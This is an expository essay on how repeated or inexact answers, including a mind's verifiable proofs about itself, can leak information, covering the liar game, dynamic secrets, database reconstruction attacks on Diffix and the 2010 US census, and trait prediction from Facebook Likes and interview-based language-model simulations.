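Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam independently proposed a game that addresses this question. One player thinks of a number and the other tries to find it by asking yes/no questions, but a limited number of the answers may be lies. Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number from one to a million if one answer may be false. It takes 25, compared with 20 if every answer is true. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys fifty years of research on the game and its variants.

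For 1,024 prices, one possible lie raises the number of questions from 10 to 14. After *q* questions, each price is consistent with *q* + 1 patterns of answers, namely the truthful pattern and the *q* patterns with one lie. No pattern may fit two prices, so *n* prices require

*n* × (*q* + 1) ≤ 2^*q*.

Thirteen questions are too few because they allow only 8,192 patterns, and 1,024 × 14 is 14,336. Fourteen questions allow 16,384 patterns, which is more than 1,024 × 15, or 15,360.

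Osthus and Watkinson's method starts by asking for the ten binary digits of the price. The answers give a leading candidate, which is the price if all ten are true. If one is false, the price is one of the ten numbers that differ from the leading candidate in a single digit. The eleventh question asks whether the price is in a group containing the leading candidate and four of the others. If the answer is no, seven candidates remain, and each is possible only if the mind has already used its one lie, so three more questions identify the price. If the answer is yes, five candidates remain, and three similar questions are again enough.

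Allowing more lies adds only modestly to the number of questions, as long as the number of lies is fixed. Dhagat and colleagues cite a result by Ronald Rivest and others that *k* lies require roughly log₂ *n* + *k* log₂ log₂ *n* questions. With *n* = 1,024 prices, each lie adds a little over three questions.

Lies can protect the secret if they make up a large enough share of the answers. In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (2008) identify the limits when the questioner may ask anything. An adaptive questioner can always learn the secret if fewer than a third of the answers are false. A questioner with a fixed list can be sure of learning it only if no more than a quarter are false.

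Dhagat and colleagues show that the form of the question still matters when the questioner can adapt. Questions about a number's binary digits make an excellent fixed list when all answers are true. But if a fixed share of the answers may be false, even an adaptive questioner who asks only about digits fails for large ranges, because the liar can concentrate its lies on one digit and no question about another digit would expose them. An adaptive questioner who asks whether the number is above a threshold can still succeed whenever fewer than a third of the answers are false, because later answers can contradict an earlier lie.

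Even when some answers are lies, a questioner that can ask any question barely needs to adapt to earlier answers. Dumitriu and Spencer (2005), in *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel*, show that when the number of candidates is large, asking the questions in two batches works almost as well as choosing each one after hearing the last answer.

### Secrets that change over time

When a secret keeps changing, old answers go out of date, which might make it safer. *Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets* (Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues, 2014) presents a model for studying this, and Mardziel's dissertation describes a series of experiments with it. In each round the secret may change, and the attacker may choose an input and observe the output. The attacker may also decide when to act on what it has learned. In the main example, a pirate captain hides gold in one of eight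 places, and a rival watches the places before raiding one.

In one experiment, the gold stays in one of eight places, and each observation shows a rival whether it lies to the east or west of a chosen point. Mardziel tried all 40,320 orders in which a rival could watch the eight places without adapting. In every order, each useful observation raises the chance of a successful raid by 1/8, so the rival needs seven to be certain. A rival who adapts doubles the chance with each observation and is certain after three. Mardziel concludes that attackers who choose their inputs in response to earlier outputs can learn exponentially more.

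In another experiment, the gold moves to a random place every four rounds, and an observation shows only whether it is in the place the rival is watching. If the rival must raid on a date fixed in advance, its chance of success drops after every move. If it can choose the date, it can keep watching until it sees the gold. Suppose it has ruled out three places by round 3 and must raid by round 5. An immediate raid has a 1/5 chance of success. If the rival waits, the gold moves and the earlier observations become useless, but it can make one new observation in round 5. This has a 1/8 chance of finding the gold and otherwise leaves seven places, so the chance of success is

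1/8 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/4.

Mardziel proves that an attacker who can choose when to act never does worse by having more time. Here the rival can make three useful observations between moves, so it has a 3/8 chance of seeing the gold in each period. Its chance of seeing the gold at least once in five periods is 1 − (5/8)⁵, or about 90%. Yet on most days a raid would probably fail, which could give the captain a false sense of security. A buyer that can check a mind's changing price every day has a similar advantage, because it can wait for a favourable answer before making an offer.

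Charging for observations deters the rival only if each one costs at least 1/7 of what a successful raid is worth. If a raid is worth 1 and each observation costs *c*, the rival's expected profit approaches 1 − 7*c* in the long run. At a lower cost, the rival makes less profit but keeps watching, and the captain almost certainly loses the gold eventually.

Frequent change can make a secret easier to discover if the changes follow a pattern. Mardziel imagines five buildings with 24 floors each. Each floor belongs to a different gang, which moves its gold from building to building in its own fixed order. The attacker knows every gang's order and can see which building holds the gold, but not which floor. If the gold never moved, the attacker would have a one in 24 chance of guessing the floor. Each move rules out the gangs that would have moved the gold to a different building. If the observations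 are reliable, the attacker can identify the floor after four of them when the gold moves every round, but needs 20 when it moves every fifth round.

These examples are simplified because exact calculations become impractical for realistic secrets. But a mind's changing positions could similarly reveal a lasting trait that governs them. If a seller cuts the lowest price it will accept by the same percentage each week, weekly proofs about that price can reveal the percentage, which a buyer can use to predict future prices.

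### When a repeated check changes its answer

Age changes in a completely predictable way. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, a blog post for the browser company Brave, describe a user who proves that they are between 20 and 22 and, two months later, that they are over 21. They warn that this user has effectively disclosed a narrow interval for their date of birth.

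Suppose a user proves that they are between 20 and 22, and two months later proves that they are over 21. Together, the proofs leave a range of possible birth dates more than a year wide. If "between 20 and 22" means that the user has had their 20th birthday but not their 22nd, the first proof leaves 24 months of possible birth dates. If "over 21" means that they have had their 21st, the second proof shows that they were at least 20 years and 10 months old at the time of the first, which leaves 14 months. The second proof therefore reveals log₂(24/14), or about 0.78 bits. Had the user given both proofs on the same day, only 12 months would remain, so the delay made the proofs slightly less revealing. If the first range includes people who are already 22, the second proof narrows the possible birth dates from 36 months to 26.

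A much sharper leak occurs when the user fails a check and later passes the same one:

| What the site learns | Possible birth dates |
|---|---|
| Aged 20 or 21 | 24 months |
| Aged 20 or 21, and over 21 on the same day | 12 months |
| Aged 20 or 21, and over 21 two months later | 14 months |
| Not yet 21, then over 21 two months later | 2 months |
| Not yet 21, then over 21 the next day | 1 day |

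A site that asks "Are you over 21?" every day is in effect working through a fixed list of birth dates, because the latest birth date that passes moves forward by one day each time. Limiting a verifier to one question therefore does not limit it to one bit if it can repeat the question and the answer can change.

Celi and colleagues recommend showing users how much a series of proofs has revealed in total. They also want to prevent sites from linking a user's separate sessions, since a site can combine only proofs it knows come from the same person.

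The same leak would affect a mind that proves every day that it still intends to keep an agreement, assuming both sides accept a computable test of that intention. Suppose the verifier thinks the intention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each day. Each successful proof reveals about 0.0014 bits, and a year of them reveals about half a bit. The first failure reveals almost 10 bits and dates the change to within a day. The verifier may then be able to guess the reason from what happened that day, such as an offer from a competitor. If the mind sends no proof, the verifier has to allow for innocent explanations, such as a computer fault.

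A monthly proof would date the change in intention only to within a month, but the other party might rely on the agreement for weeks after the mind had abandoned it. The verifier might also be able to find the exact date. If the mind publishes a commitment to its state every day and agrees to prove statements about past states, the verifier can respond to a failed monthly proof by asking whether the intention was still intact on day 15. If it was, the verifier asks about day 22, and otherwise about day 7. If the intention changed only once, the verifier can find the day with at most five questions.

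## Can vague or inexact answers be put back together?

A mind could try to reveal less by being vague, for example by proving that it has between 40 and 50 of 100 dispositions rather than proving the exact number. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that someone who collects enough vague answers of this kind can recover almost all of the underlying details.

Their model is a database of *n* entries, each either yes or no. A questioner picks any subset of the entries, asks how many are yes, and receives a number that may be slightly wrong. For a mind, the entries might be *n* dispositions, such as whether it would break a promise to avoid a particular loss. Proving that between 40 and 50 of them hold amounts to answering "45" with an error of at most 5. A database that adds random noise to its answers will occasionally be far off, but soundness prevents a mind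 from proving a false range. The verifier therefore has a firm limit on every error, which the attack needs.

Exact counts are unsafe. If a mind proves that it has 45 of 100 dispositions, then proves that it has 44 when the verifier leaves one out, the verifier learns that it has the omitted disposition. Ranges seem to prevent this, since the mind can prove "between 40 and 50" both times.

### Why every list that fits is nearly right

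Suppose the verifier asks about every possible subset, and every answer is within *E* of the true count. The verifier then searches for any list of *n* yes/no entries that agrees with all the answers to within *E*. At least one such list exists, because the true one agrees. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, give a short proof that any list the verifier finds is wrong in at most 4*E* places:

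1. Consider all the entries that are really yes but that the verifier's list gives as no. They form a subset, so the verifier asked about it. The true count for this subset is its full size, and the count according to the list is 0. Both are within *E* of the same answer, so they differ by at most 2*E*, and the subset has at most 2*E* members.
2. Now consider the entries that are really no but that the list gives as yes. Here the true count is 0 and the list's count is the full size, so this subset also has at most 2*E* members.
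3. Every mistake is of one kind or the other, so there are at most 4*E* in total.

With 1,000 dispositions and an error of at most 5, the verifier gets at least 980 right. The verifier doesn't need to know which subsets expose the mistakes. If a list is wrong in 30 places, it either wrongly includes at least 15 dispositions or wrongly leaves out at least 15. For those 15 entries, the true count and the list's count differ by 15. A range 10 wide, such as 40 to 50, can't contain both counts, so the answer for that subset rules out the list.

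The verifier can recover at least 80% of the entries even when answers are off by up to 5% of *n*. The guarantee becomes no better than tossing coins only when the error reaches an eighth of *n*. For 1,000 dispositions, that is an error of 125 in either direction, or a range 250 wide.

Dwork, Smith and colleagues conclude in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* that nobody can publish a blurred table that lets people get fairly accurate answers to any counting question they later think of and still keep the entries private. The same would apply to a blurred profile of a mind. But the attack as described can't be carried out on a long list, because 1,000 dispositions have 2^1000 subsets, a number with 302 digits.

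### Ranges with fixed boundaries

The proof makes no assumption about how the mind chooses its ranges, and the most obvious choice is much worse than the proof requires. Suppose the mind always uses the same ranges, 0–9, 10–19, 20–29 and so on, and that at least ten of its 1,000 dispositions hold. A verifier that can choose each question after seeing the last answer can then recover all of them exactly:

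1. The verifier puts the dispositions in order and searches by halving for the place where the count leaves the 0–9 range. Suppose the first 36 dispositions are in that range and the first 37 are not. Then exactly nine of the first 36 hold, and so does the 37th.
2. The verifier adds each later disposition in turn to the first 36. The range changes only if that disposition holds.
3. It removes each of the first 36 in turn from the first 37, exactly ten of which hold. The range drops back only if the removed disposition holds.

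This takes at most 1,009 questions, hardly more than asking about every disposition directly.

To prevent this, the mind could place each range at random around the true count. It would then have to give the same range whenever it received the same question. Otherwise, someone could repeat the question and compare the ranges. The true count lies in all of them, and their overlap would soon shrink to a single number. The mind would also have to recognise when two differently worded questions were about the same subset.

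*Reconstruction*, part of the documentation for OpenDP's privacy software, includes an exercise showing that coarser rounding can reveal more. The exercise uses census survey records for 100 people, 40 of whom have a "yes" in the column the attacker wants to learn. The attacker knows everything else about them and asks for the number of yeses in 200 random subsets. With exact answers, the attacker recovers the whole column. With answers rounded to the nearest 20, it gets 55% right, which is worse than the 60% it would get by putting "no" for everyone. With answers rounded to the nearest 40, it gets 73% right. The average count is about 20, so rounding to the nearest 20 makes nearly every answer 20, while rounding to the nearest 40 turns about half of them into 0 and half into 40. The attack uses a simple fitting method and fixed questions. An attacker that could choose subsets freely could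 find one whose count is at a rounding boundary and use it to recover the whole column in either case.

### Random questions and linear programming

Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that needs far fewer questions and works however the mind places its ranges, provided they are narrow enough:

1. The verifier chooses subsets at random, in effect tossing a coin for each disposition to decide whether to include it.
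2. It treats each proven range as a constraint. If the mind proves that between 240 and 250 of the dispositions in a subset hold, the entries for that subset, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, must add up to a number between 240 and 250.
3. It temporarily allows each entry to be any number from 0 to 1. A computer can then find values that satisfy all the constraints by linear programming, a standard method that is fast even for large problems. Insisting on whole numbers would make the search much harder.
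4. It rounds each value to 0 or 1.

To see why this works, suppose a list is wrong in *d* places. A random subset includes some of the mistakes and leaves out others, so the list's count usually differs from the true count by at least about half of √*d*. Over many random subsets, some differences will be larger. But if the list fits every answer, no difference can exceed 2*E*, so *d* is at most a fixed multiple of *E*². The full proof also has to handle the fractional values.

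The attack recovers nearly everything if the error *E* is well below √*n*. For a million dispositions, √*n* is 1,000. With an error of 100, the number of mistakes would be a modest multiple of *E*², or 10,000 (1% of the total).

The limit of √*n* arises because a verifier can already predict a random count to about that accuracy. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 dispositions an even chance, independently of the others, and asks about 500 of them. It expects about 250 yeses, with a standard deviation of 11. It would have put the probability of a count between 240 and 250 at about 0.34, so a proof of this reveals about 1.5 bits. It would have been about 98% sure that the count was between 225 and 275, so a proof of that reveals only about 0.03 bits. Asking about every subset works with larger errors because a few subsets have counts the verifier would never have predicted, such as one that happens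 to contain only yeses.

The original analysis needed more than *n* questions, by a factor that grows slowly with *n*. Later researchers reduced this to a constant multiple of *n*. According to Dwork and colleagues, the answers to even 1.1*n* random questions are enough for an attacker with unlimited computing power, and asking more allows for slightly larger errors.

The verifier can choose all of these questions before hearing any answers. Requiring the questions to be fixed in advance therefore doesn't protect a mind on its own, though it is a good defence when the questions are about thresholds on a price.

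### Two sharper attacks

In 2008, Dwork and Yekhanin, in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, replaced the random questions with *n* carefully chosen ones. A version with four dispositions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, shows the idea. The verifier asks how many of the four hold, and then how many hold in each of the pairs *a* and *b*, *a* and *c*, and *a* and *d*. Suppose the answers are 3, 1, 2 and 2. The three pairs together count *a* three times and the others once, so subtracting the total leaves 2*a*:

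*a* = (1 + 2 + 2 − 3) / 2 = 1.

Similarly, *b* = (3 + 1 − 2 − 2) / 2 = 0, and *c* and *d* both come to 1.

For longer lists, the verifier asks for the total and for the counts in *n* − 1 different halves of the list. Each answer has a weight of only 2/*n* in almost every estimate, so an error in one answer has little effect, and the errors can all add up in the same direction for at most a few dispositions. Like the linear-programming attack, this attack assumes that every answer has an error well below √*n*, but it is much faster.

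Dwork and colleagues show that a version with about 2*n* questions gets at most 16*E*² entries wrong. If a mind has 65,536 dispositions and proves only that each answer lies in a range 10 wide, *E* is 5, so the verifier gets at most 400 dispositions wrong and more than 99% right. With ranges of the same width, the bound is also 400 for a list of 1,024 dispositions, which guarantees that only about 61% are right.

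Dwork and Yekhanin's other attack works even if nearly half of the answers are arbitrarily wrong. It requires weighted questions, in which each entry counts for a chosen number of points, and recovers one entry at a time. To learn whether the first entry is a yes, the verifier could ask a question that gives a large weight to that entry and none to the others, but the answer might be wrong. The verifier instead asks a series of random-looking questions that lie on a curve passing through that question. The correct answers follow a quadratic formula, in arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by a prime. The verifier searches for the quadratic that fits more than half of the answers and uses it to calculate the answer to the question about the first entry.

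An attacker can recover an entry with probability at least 3/4 by asking 2,002 questions with weights up to 2,002, even if 40% of the answers are wrong. Repeating the attack raises that probability. The number of questions doesn't depend on the size of the database. But the other 60% of answers must be correct to within about 13 points, even though a single entry can contribute up to 2,002. Dwork and Yekhanin call this the weakest aspect of their result.

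In the liar game, a questioner who fixes the questions in advance can be sure to succeed only if no more than a quarter of the answers are false. This attack can tolerate more false answers because each answer is a number with many possible values instead of a yes or no. No method can succeed in general if half the answers are wrong, because a mind could describe its true dispositions in half of its answers and their exact opposites in the rest. A mind that gives only sound proofs about itself cannot use this defence.

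### The attack on Diffix

Reconstruction was only theoretical until Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, tried it on Diffix, a commercial product made by Aircloak. Diffix sits between an analyst and a private database, and answers an unlimited number of counting questions with a little random noise added to each answer. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

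Diffix's designers had anticipated the obvious attacks. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains that Diffix repeats the same noise when it receives the same question, so an analyst cannot remove the noise by asking many times and averaging the answers. Diffix also adds a layer of noise for each condition in a question. An analyst who picks out a random subset of *n* members by naming them needs about *n* conditions, which raises the noise to around √*n* and defeats the efficient reconstruction attack.

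Cohen and Nissim therefore needed a short description that picked out a random-looking subset. One of their questions doubled each client's identification number, raised the result to the power 0.7, and selected the clients for whom the third digit after the decimal point was below 5. This formula selects about half of the clients in no meaningful pattern, but Diffix treated it as a single condition. They produced 3,500 different questions by varying the multiplier, the power and the digit.

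They attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the client numbers and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status. They chose four ranges of client numbers, containing 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans, and asked 3,500 questions about each range. The noise in the answers had a standard deviation of 4 and no firm upper limit, so they used a variant of linear programming that finds the list with the smallest total error instead of one that fits every answer within a fixed bound. It correctly recovered the status of all 455 loans in these ranges.

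They asked many more questions than the theory seems to require, at least 24 for every loan. In simulations with 100 entries and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% after 1,150 questions and 99% after 2,050. With 2,550 questions, average accuracy fell below 95% once the standard deviation of the noise reached 7. A laptop solved each problem in under four seconds.

Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that mostly identify single users. In the summer of 2020, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around the ban in an attack on a database of taxi rides. They took their random-looking digits from the pick-up latitude, which Diffix did not treat as identifying because many rides in the full table had the same value. They restricted the questions to rides of a few particular lengths, which left about 450 rides with distinct latitudes. They recovered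 passengers' payment methods with more than 95% accuracy. They also reconstructed about 90% of the social security numbers in the table by asking for sums of single digits. Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* warns that this cycle of attacks and repairs may never end.

A mind that judged questions by their wording would be vulnerable to the same trick. "How many of your dispositions have a catalogue number whose square root has an even third decimal digit?" sounds meaningless, but the answers to a few thousand such questions could reveal the whole catalogue.

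### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tested whether its published tables, which nobody had chosen for an attack, could reveal individual answers. The Bureau had swapped some households between locations to protect them, but then published exact counts from the resulting file of 308.7 million individual records. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. These contain about 5 billion independent statistics, or 16 per person, on residents' age, sex, race and ethnicity. Most are for individual census blocks, the smallest census areas, some of which have a single resident.

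One block in Alabama had 16 residents. One table gave their sexes and age groups, another showed that four were White and 12 Black, a third showed that none was Hispanic, and others gave the sexes and age groups for each race. Only one set of 16 records fits all the tables. It includes one man aged 67 to 69, who is listed as White and not Hispanic, so anyone who knows that a man of that age lives there can work out how the file records his race and ethnicity. For larger blocks, Abowd and colleagues had a computer search for whole-number solutions to all the equations given by the tables.

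They also calculated, from public data alone, how much any two solutions for a block could differ. With ages divided into 38 groups, only one solution was possible for 70% of inhabited blocks, where 97 million people lived. An attacker would therefore know for certain that the records for those blocks matched the Bureau's file. Without two of the 34 sets of tables, both about race, the solution was unique for only 83 million people.

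The Bureau then simulated an attacker who has a commercial list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker matches each person on the list to a reconstructed record and reads off their race and ethnicity. Earlier versions of these results drew strong criticism, but they also helped persuade the Bureau to adopt differential privacy, a method of adding calibrated noise, for the 2020 census.

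Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Census Bureau had not compared its reconstruction's success with guessing. In the Bureau's original experiment, 46.48% of the reconstructed records matched a real person in the same block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated blocks of realistic sizes and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched someone in the block 52.6% of the time. If the guesser also assumed that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity in the block, 40.9% of guesses would match on all four. On this evidence, the reconstruction did little better than chance overall, but it had a clear advantage in blocks with fewer than ten people. There it was right just over 20% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random guesses of age and sex alone.

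Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that the Bureau's reconstruction was one of a practically infinite number of possible reconstructions. In one part of Wyoming, the tables show 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 spread over nine blocks, but give their exact ages only for the area as a whole. There are 308,880 ways to assign the ages to the men. Muralidhar produced ten reconstructions for all 338 men aged 25 to 29 in the area and matched each reconstruction to a simulated list of names. On average, two of the reconstructions gave the same record the same name only 16% of the time.

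Abowd and colleagues reply that exact ages are not needed. Muralidhar's reconstructions all give the same number of Black men aged 25 to 29 in each block, and differ only in the men's exact ages. Compared with the original census responses, 46.6% of reconstructed records are correct if the exact age has to match, and 91.9% are correct if the age group is enough. They also object that Ruggles and Van Riper allowed several guesses to match the same person.

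On guessing, they concede that the critics are right about the population as a whole. But they argue that the test of a privacy breach is whether the attacker learns something that it could not have inferred if the person had been left out of the census. If nearly everyone in a block is White, anyone can guess that a particular resident is White, and this would be true even if that resident had never replied. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* makes a similar point for the critics' side, arguing that the Bureau intends its data to support such guesses. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked separately at people whose race or ethnicity differs from the commonest in their block, who are the only resident of their sex and age group, and whose block has a unique solution. The figures show how often each method was right about race and ethnicity when it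 made an inference:

| People and attacker's list | Reconstruction | Guessing the block's commonest answer | Guessing in proportion to the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial list | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, accurate list | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Unusual residents, commercial list | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Unusual residents, accurate list | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

Guessing in proportion is a fairer comparison than guessing the most common answer, which always fails for these people because they were selected for differing from it. The reconstruction still does more than four times as well as proportional guessing. It also shows the attacker which residents are unusual, which guessing cannot do. With the accurate list, the reconstruction correctly identified the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million such people.

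The two sides were therefore largely measuring different things. The reconstruction reveals little about typical people that an attacker couldn't already guess, but a great deal about people who differ from their neighbours. Proofs about a mind would probably also expose mainly its rare dispositions.

The critics also doubt that anyone would bother, which is harder to answer. Ruggles argues that an investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. But an attacker who calculates which blocks have a unique solution can ignore the rest. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the census, reports no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper add that the census collects little information that is sensitive or hard to find elsewhere. Neither point would apply to a mind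 in a negotiation, because the other side has a strong motive and no other source.

### When the method would fail on a mind

These attacks need a number of answers comparable to the number of entries. If a verifier proposes each range and the mind proves whether the count is inside it, 50 answers remove at most 50 bits of uncertainty on average, so they cannot reconstruct 1,000 independent dispositions. They can still expose a few dispositions. For example, if the mind proves that at least nine of ten named dispositions hold, those ten have an average probability of at least 90%, even if the other 990 stay hidden.

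The verifier also has to know which entries each question covers. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, calls this an important practical limitation, because the standard attack assumes that the attacker knows everyone's full record except for one sensitive attribute. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of a mind's dispositions. If a mind proves that it would yield on between 40 and 50 of its 100 firmest commitments, and the verifier doesn't know what those commitments are, the verifier can't write down the constraints. But a partial catalogue might be enough. In a simulation, Cohen and Nissim assumed that the attacker knew only that client numbers lay between 2,500 and 2,600. The attack found 11 of the 12 numbers in use and wrongly included none. A verifier could list every disposition that a mind might have and count the ones it lacks as "no" answers.

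Many questions about minds are not counts. "Do you intend to keep this agreement?" has no obvious place in a system of equations, and neither does "Do you have any of these traits?", since a yes is the same for one trait as for ten. But Dwork and colleagues explain that the attacks also work on counts of people with particular combinations of attributes, and on the published coefficients of some statistical models that predict a yes or no. They would also work on a personality score that adds up points for different dispositions. If the entries are numbers instead of yeses and noes, the attack that uses every subset still limits the sum of all the mistakes in the reconstruction to 4*E*.

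The entries must also stay the same while the verifier collects answers. The census tables meet this condition because they all describe the population on one day. But if a mind's dispositions change between proofs, or depend on how the verifier frames the question, the constraints describe different lists, and there may be no solution that fits them all.

Even a long series of exact counts can be harmless if the questions do not overlap. Suppose a mind divides 1,000 dispositions into 100 groups of ten and proves that exactly five hold in each group. There are 252 ways to choose five from ten, so 252^100 lists fit the answers, and the verifier cannot tell which is true. Dwork and colleagues show that, in general, reconstruction works if any two lists that differ in many places have counts that differ by more than 2*E* on at least one permitted question. If the counts for two very different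 lists differ by at most 2*E* on every question, some set of answers fits both lists, and no method can determine which is true.

Preventing reconstruction does not by itself keep a mind's dispositions private. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives the example of a database that discards a random half of its records and answers every question from the rest. The counts, once doubled, are still accurate enough for most purposes, and nobody can reconstruct the discarded half. But the answers can reveal everything about the remaining half.

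## What has been recovered about people and AI systems from many small facts?

A mind's beliefs, traits and habits partly predict one another, so a verifier might learn about dispositions that no proof covered. In a database whose entries are unrelated, by contrast, an attacker can recover an entry only by asking questions that cover it.

How much one answer reveals about another depends on how strongly the two are correlated. With a correlation *r* of 0, neither helps to predict the other, and with a correlation of 1, each determines the other. If the two quantities follow bell curves, learning one gives an average of

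½ × log₂(1 / (1 − *r*²)) bits

about the other. That is 0.2 bits for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.2 bits for a correlation of 0.9.

People's attitudes are only loosely connected. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave 1,052 American adults the General Social Survey, a questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The average strength of the correlation between two answers was 0.12, which means that one answer provides about 0.01 bits of information about another. The single pattern that best summarised all the answers accounted for only 14% of their variation. By this measure, a person's attitudes are closer to independent facts than to the consequences of a few deep traits. But many weak clues can add up, and some answers are much more closely linked than the average pair.

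It is easy to overestimate how much information people leak in this way. As in the census dispute, a correct prediction about someone may not depend on anything that person disclosed. Their disclosures account only for the improvement over what anyone could have guessed without them. Even that improvement usually relies on data about other people, since one fact about a person hints at another only if the two go together in others. Other people can reveal that connection even if the person withholds the first fact.

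### Traits predicted from Facebook Likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) reports a study of 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, 170 each on average. Many had also taken personality tests or answered surveys. The researchers condensed 55,814 different Likes into at most 100 underlying patterns, used these to predict each trait, and tested the predictions on people whose data they had held back.

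For traits with two categories, the score is how often the model correctly identified which person was which when given one random person from each category. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 95% for Black and white Americans, 93% for men and women, 88% for gay and straight men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. It scored only 60% for whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21.

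These scores overstate what a verifier would know about one person, especially if the trait is rare. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, based on the interests in their profiles. If the model's scores for gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that correctly flags 80% of gay men also flags about 20% of straight men. Only about 15% of the flagged men would be gay, though that is more than three times the share in the sample.

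Fewer than 5% of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular pages that were each only slightly informative, such as "Britney Spears". Liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. A mind that avoided direct questions about a trait could similarly reveal it through seemingly unrelated answers.

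Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, and lower for the other three of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists commonly measure. A correlation of 0.43 gives about 0.15 bits of information. Kosinski and colleagues point out that when the same people took the test twice, their openness scores had a correlation of only 0.50. The Likes were therefore almost as informative about openness as the test was, but the test had just 20 questions for all five traits and was not very reliable.

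Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, used a 100-question test and 86,220 volunteers. Predictions from Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own scores, compared with 0.49 for the judgments of their Facebook friends. In bits, that is 0.27 against 0.20. An announcement by the University of Cambridge, *Facebook's Infection*, gives the number of Likes the computer needed to do better than different kinds of judge:

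| Human judge | Likes needed |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or housemate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

The comparison somewhat favours the computer, because it had learned from thousands of other people's scores on the test it had to predict, while the human judges filled in a ten-question form. The numbers also show that returns diminish quickly. Kosinski and colleagues likewise found that one random Like gave better predictions than guessing, and that each further Like added less. One reason is that later Likes partly repeat what earlier ones revealed.

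Later studies of other digital traces did not do much better. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a review that found average correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for the five traits and another that found an average of about 0.3.

Few of these figures show how much a verifier could have predicted from age, sex or education alone. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) made that comparison for 2,623 Americans. Likes and status updates explained 6% to 16% of the variation in income beyond what socio-demographic facts explained. The best combined prediction correlated at 0.49 with actual income, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

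*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can judge personality from Facebook posts without being trained on thousands of test scores. Four models were given a user's posts and asked to answer a 60-question personality test as that user. The study compared their answers with those they gave without the posts, and with random draws from typical scores. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error. The models often gave middling scores to people whose real scores were very high or very low.

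When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4, one of the four models, the user's actual trait scores, it could fill in the test fairly consistently, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. So its main difficulty was finding the traits in the posts. All four models are far behind the best of 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the contrast with the earlier studies suggests that a verifier inferring traits from incidental facts benefits greatly from data about many comparable minds. Data about people might serve for an emulated human brain, but nobody would have data about comparable minds for the first AI system of a new kind.

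### Simulating a person from an interview

Researchers have also tried to predict how a particular person would answer almost any question. They give a language model a lot of information about the person and ask it to answer as that person would. The result is often called a digital twin.

Park and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 people for about two hours each, on topics from childhood to views on current issues. The participants also completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The latest version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that largely duplicated other questions or the interview.

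| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

At 72.8% accuracy, Claude would get about 109 of 150 questions right. Always giving the most common answer would get 89 right, and participants reproducing their own answers would get 119. Each person's disclosures therefore added about 20 correct answers out of a possible 30. Claude's accuracy is 92% of the participants' own, but that figure overstates what the disclosures added, because always giving the most common answer already reaches 75%.

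Most of the benefit of the interviews remained when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved about three quarters of the improvement over demographic facts. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answers to roughly another four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. For the remaining questions, the model presumably relied mostly on what people in general would answer.

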